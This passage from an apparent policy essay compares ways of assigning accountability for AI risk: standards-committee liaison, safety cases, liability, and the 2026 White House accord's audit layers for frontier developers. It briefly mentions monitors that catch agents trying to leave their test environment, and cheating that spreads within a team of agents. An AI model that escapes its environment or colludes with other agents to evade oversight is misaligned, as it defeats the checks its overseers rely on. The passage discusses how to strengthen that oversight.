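Liaison takes the least effort of these methods and is the weakest. It lets one committee see another's drafts, which can expose a gap before publication. Roberts and Ziosi report that the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which writes benchmarks, have liaisons with SC 42. The committee's links with government AI safety institutes seemed weak, even though those institutes develop many of the methods for testing advanced models.

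A liaison partner can raise a subject, but the committee doesn't have to take it on. A joint working group is a closer form of cooperation because both sides write the document. SC 42 is preparing the TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, so specialists in neural networks and specialists in safety relays have to agree on one text. But neither a liaison nor a joint working group creates a body that can stop a product. Cooperation can also start late, as it did with the aviation subgroup on security.

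The table compares the five methods against the three conditions of the ownership test.

| Method | Who is responsible | Authority over those who create the risk | Evidence before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | The employer, with a regulator to enforce the duty | Orders to improve or stop, and prosecution | If an inspector asks |
| Whole-system safety case | The company that makes the case | Only if a regulator or customer insists on it | Yes, but the company selects it |
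| Liability | The manufacturer | Courts award damages afterwards | Mainly if an insurer asks |
| Dated list of exclusions | The named recipient, if it agrees | Whatever powers the recipient already has | None by itself |
| Liaison | Nobody | None | Shared drafts and comments |

Only the general duty can meet all three conditions on its own, but its evidence depends on an inspector being curious enough to look for it. A safety case would show the inspector where to look. Britain combined the two for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Regulations adopted in 1992 require an operator to submit a safety case for the whole installation, and the operator may not run it until the regulator has accepted the case. This approach is expensive and would be excessive for a complaints assistant, but it seems more proportionate for the most capable AI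 models, whose developers currently make their safety arguments mainly in-house.

### What the White House accord's auditors would audit against

The United States has chosen a lighter arrangement for those developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX.

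webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not gain access to computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same thing independently, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

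The accord has no legal force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The text uses "will" only for meeting regularly to set standards and best practices. The article's writer, Connor Martin, used to work on US agreements with companies about foreign investment. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable and enforceable, and the accord would fail that test.

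Londono (2026) is more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, and considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, although it leaves other questions open. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have since agreed, on 3 December, to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls, all by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

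The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. An auditor who starts on 1 January will have a company's plan for its controls, but perhaps no agreed minimum to compare the controls with. The company might ask the auditor to help write one, but Desai's article explains that a firm that helped design the controls is poorly placed to judge them.

Even with the standards in place, the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company has a monitor that should alert staff within ten minutes whenever an agent tries to leave its test environment. The auditor stages 500 attempts, and the monitor catches 495 in time, so the control works almost exactly as intended. But if the company has no control for cheating that spreads within a team of agents, the auditor has nothing to test and no failure to report, so the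 audit excludes that risk too.

Existing documents could provide an outside yardstick, though none fits well. Under ISO/IEC 42001 and the frontier safety frameworks, the company decides much of the scope, and the accord does not refer auditors to the broader EU code of practice. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's internal controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. It could help customers who buy agents, but agents are only part of what a frontier developer has to control.

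*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more demanding audits. Auditors would check a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, and could choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. They would examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of its models, because a sound test of one component can give a false impression of the rest. The proposal also covers unintended behaviour and social effects such as addiction to AI, neither of which fits easily into the areas the accord mentions.

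Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding include the assumptions behind it and expire automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. They grade audits from level 1, the best current practice, to level 4, where an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and acknowledge that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The accord specifies no level, so one company could hire an auditor for a few weeks of interviews and another could hire one for a deep technical investigation.

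An auditor under the accord cannot stop a training run or a release. The board committee could own the risks it hears about, because it can demand reports and insist on repairs, but it is part of the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would improve the evidence but would not give anyone outside the company authority over the model. California offers a partial substitute. If a company wrote its minimum standards into the safety framework that state law requires it to publish, the state could fine it for breaking them.
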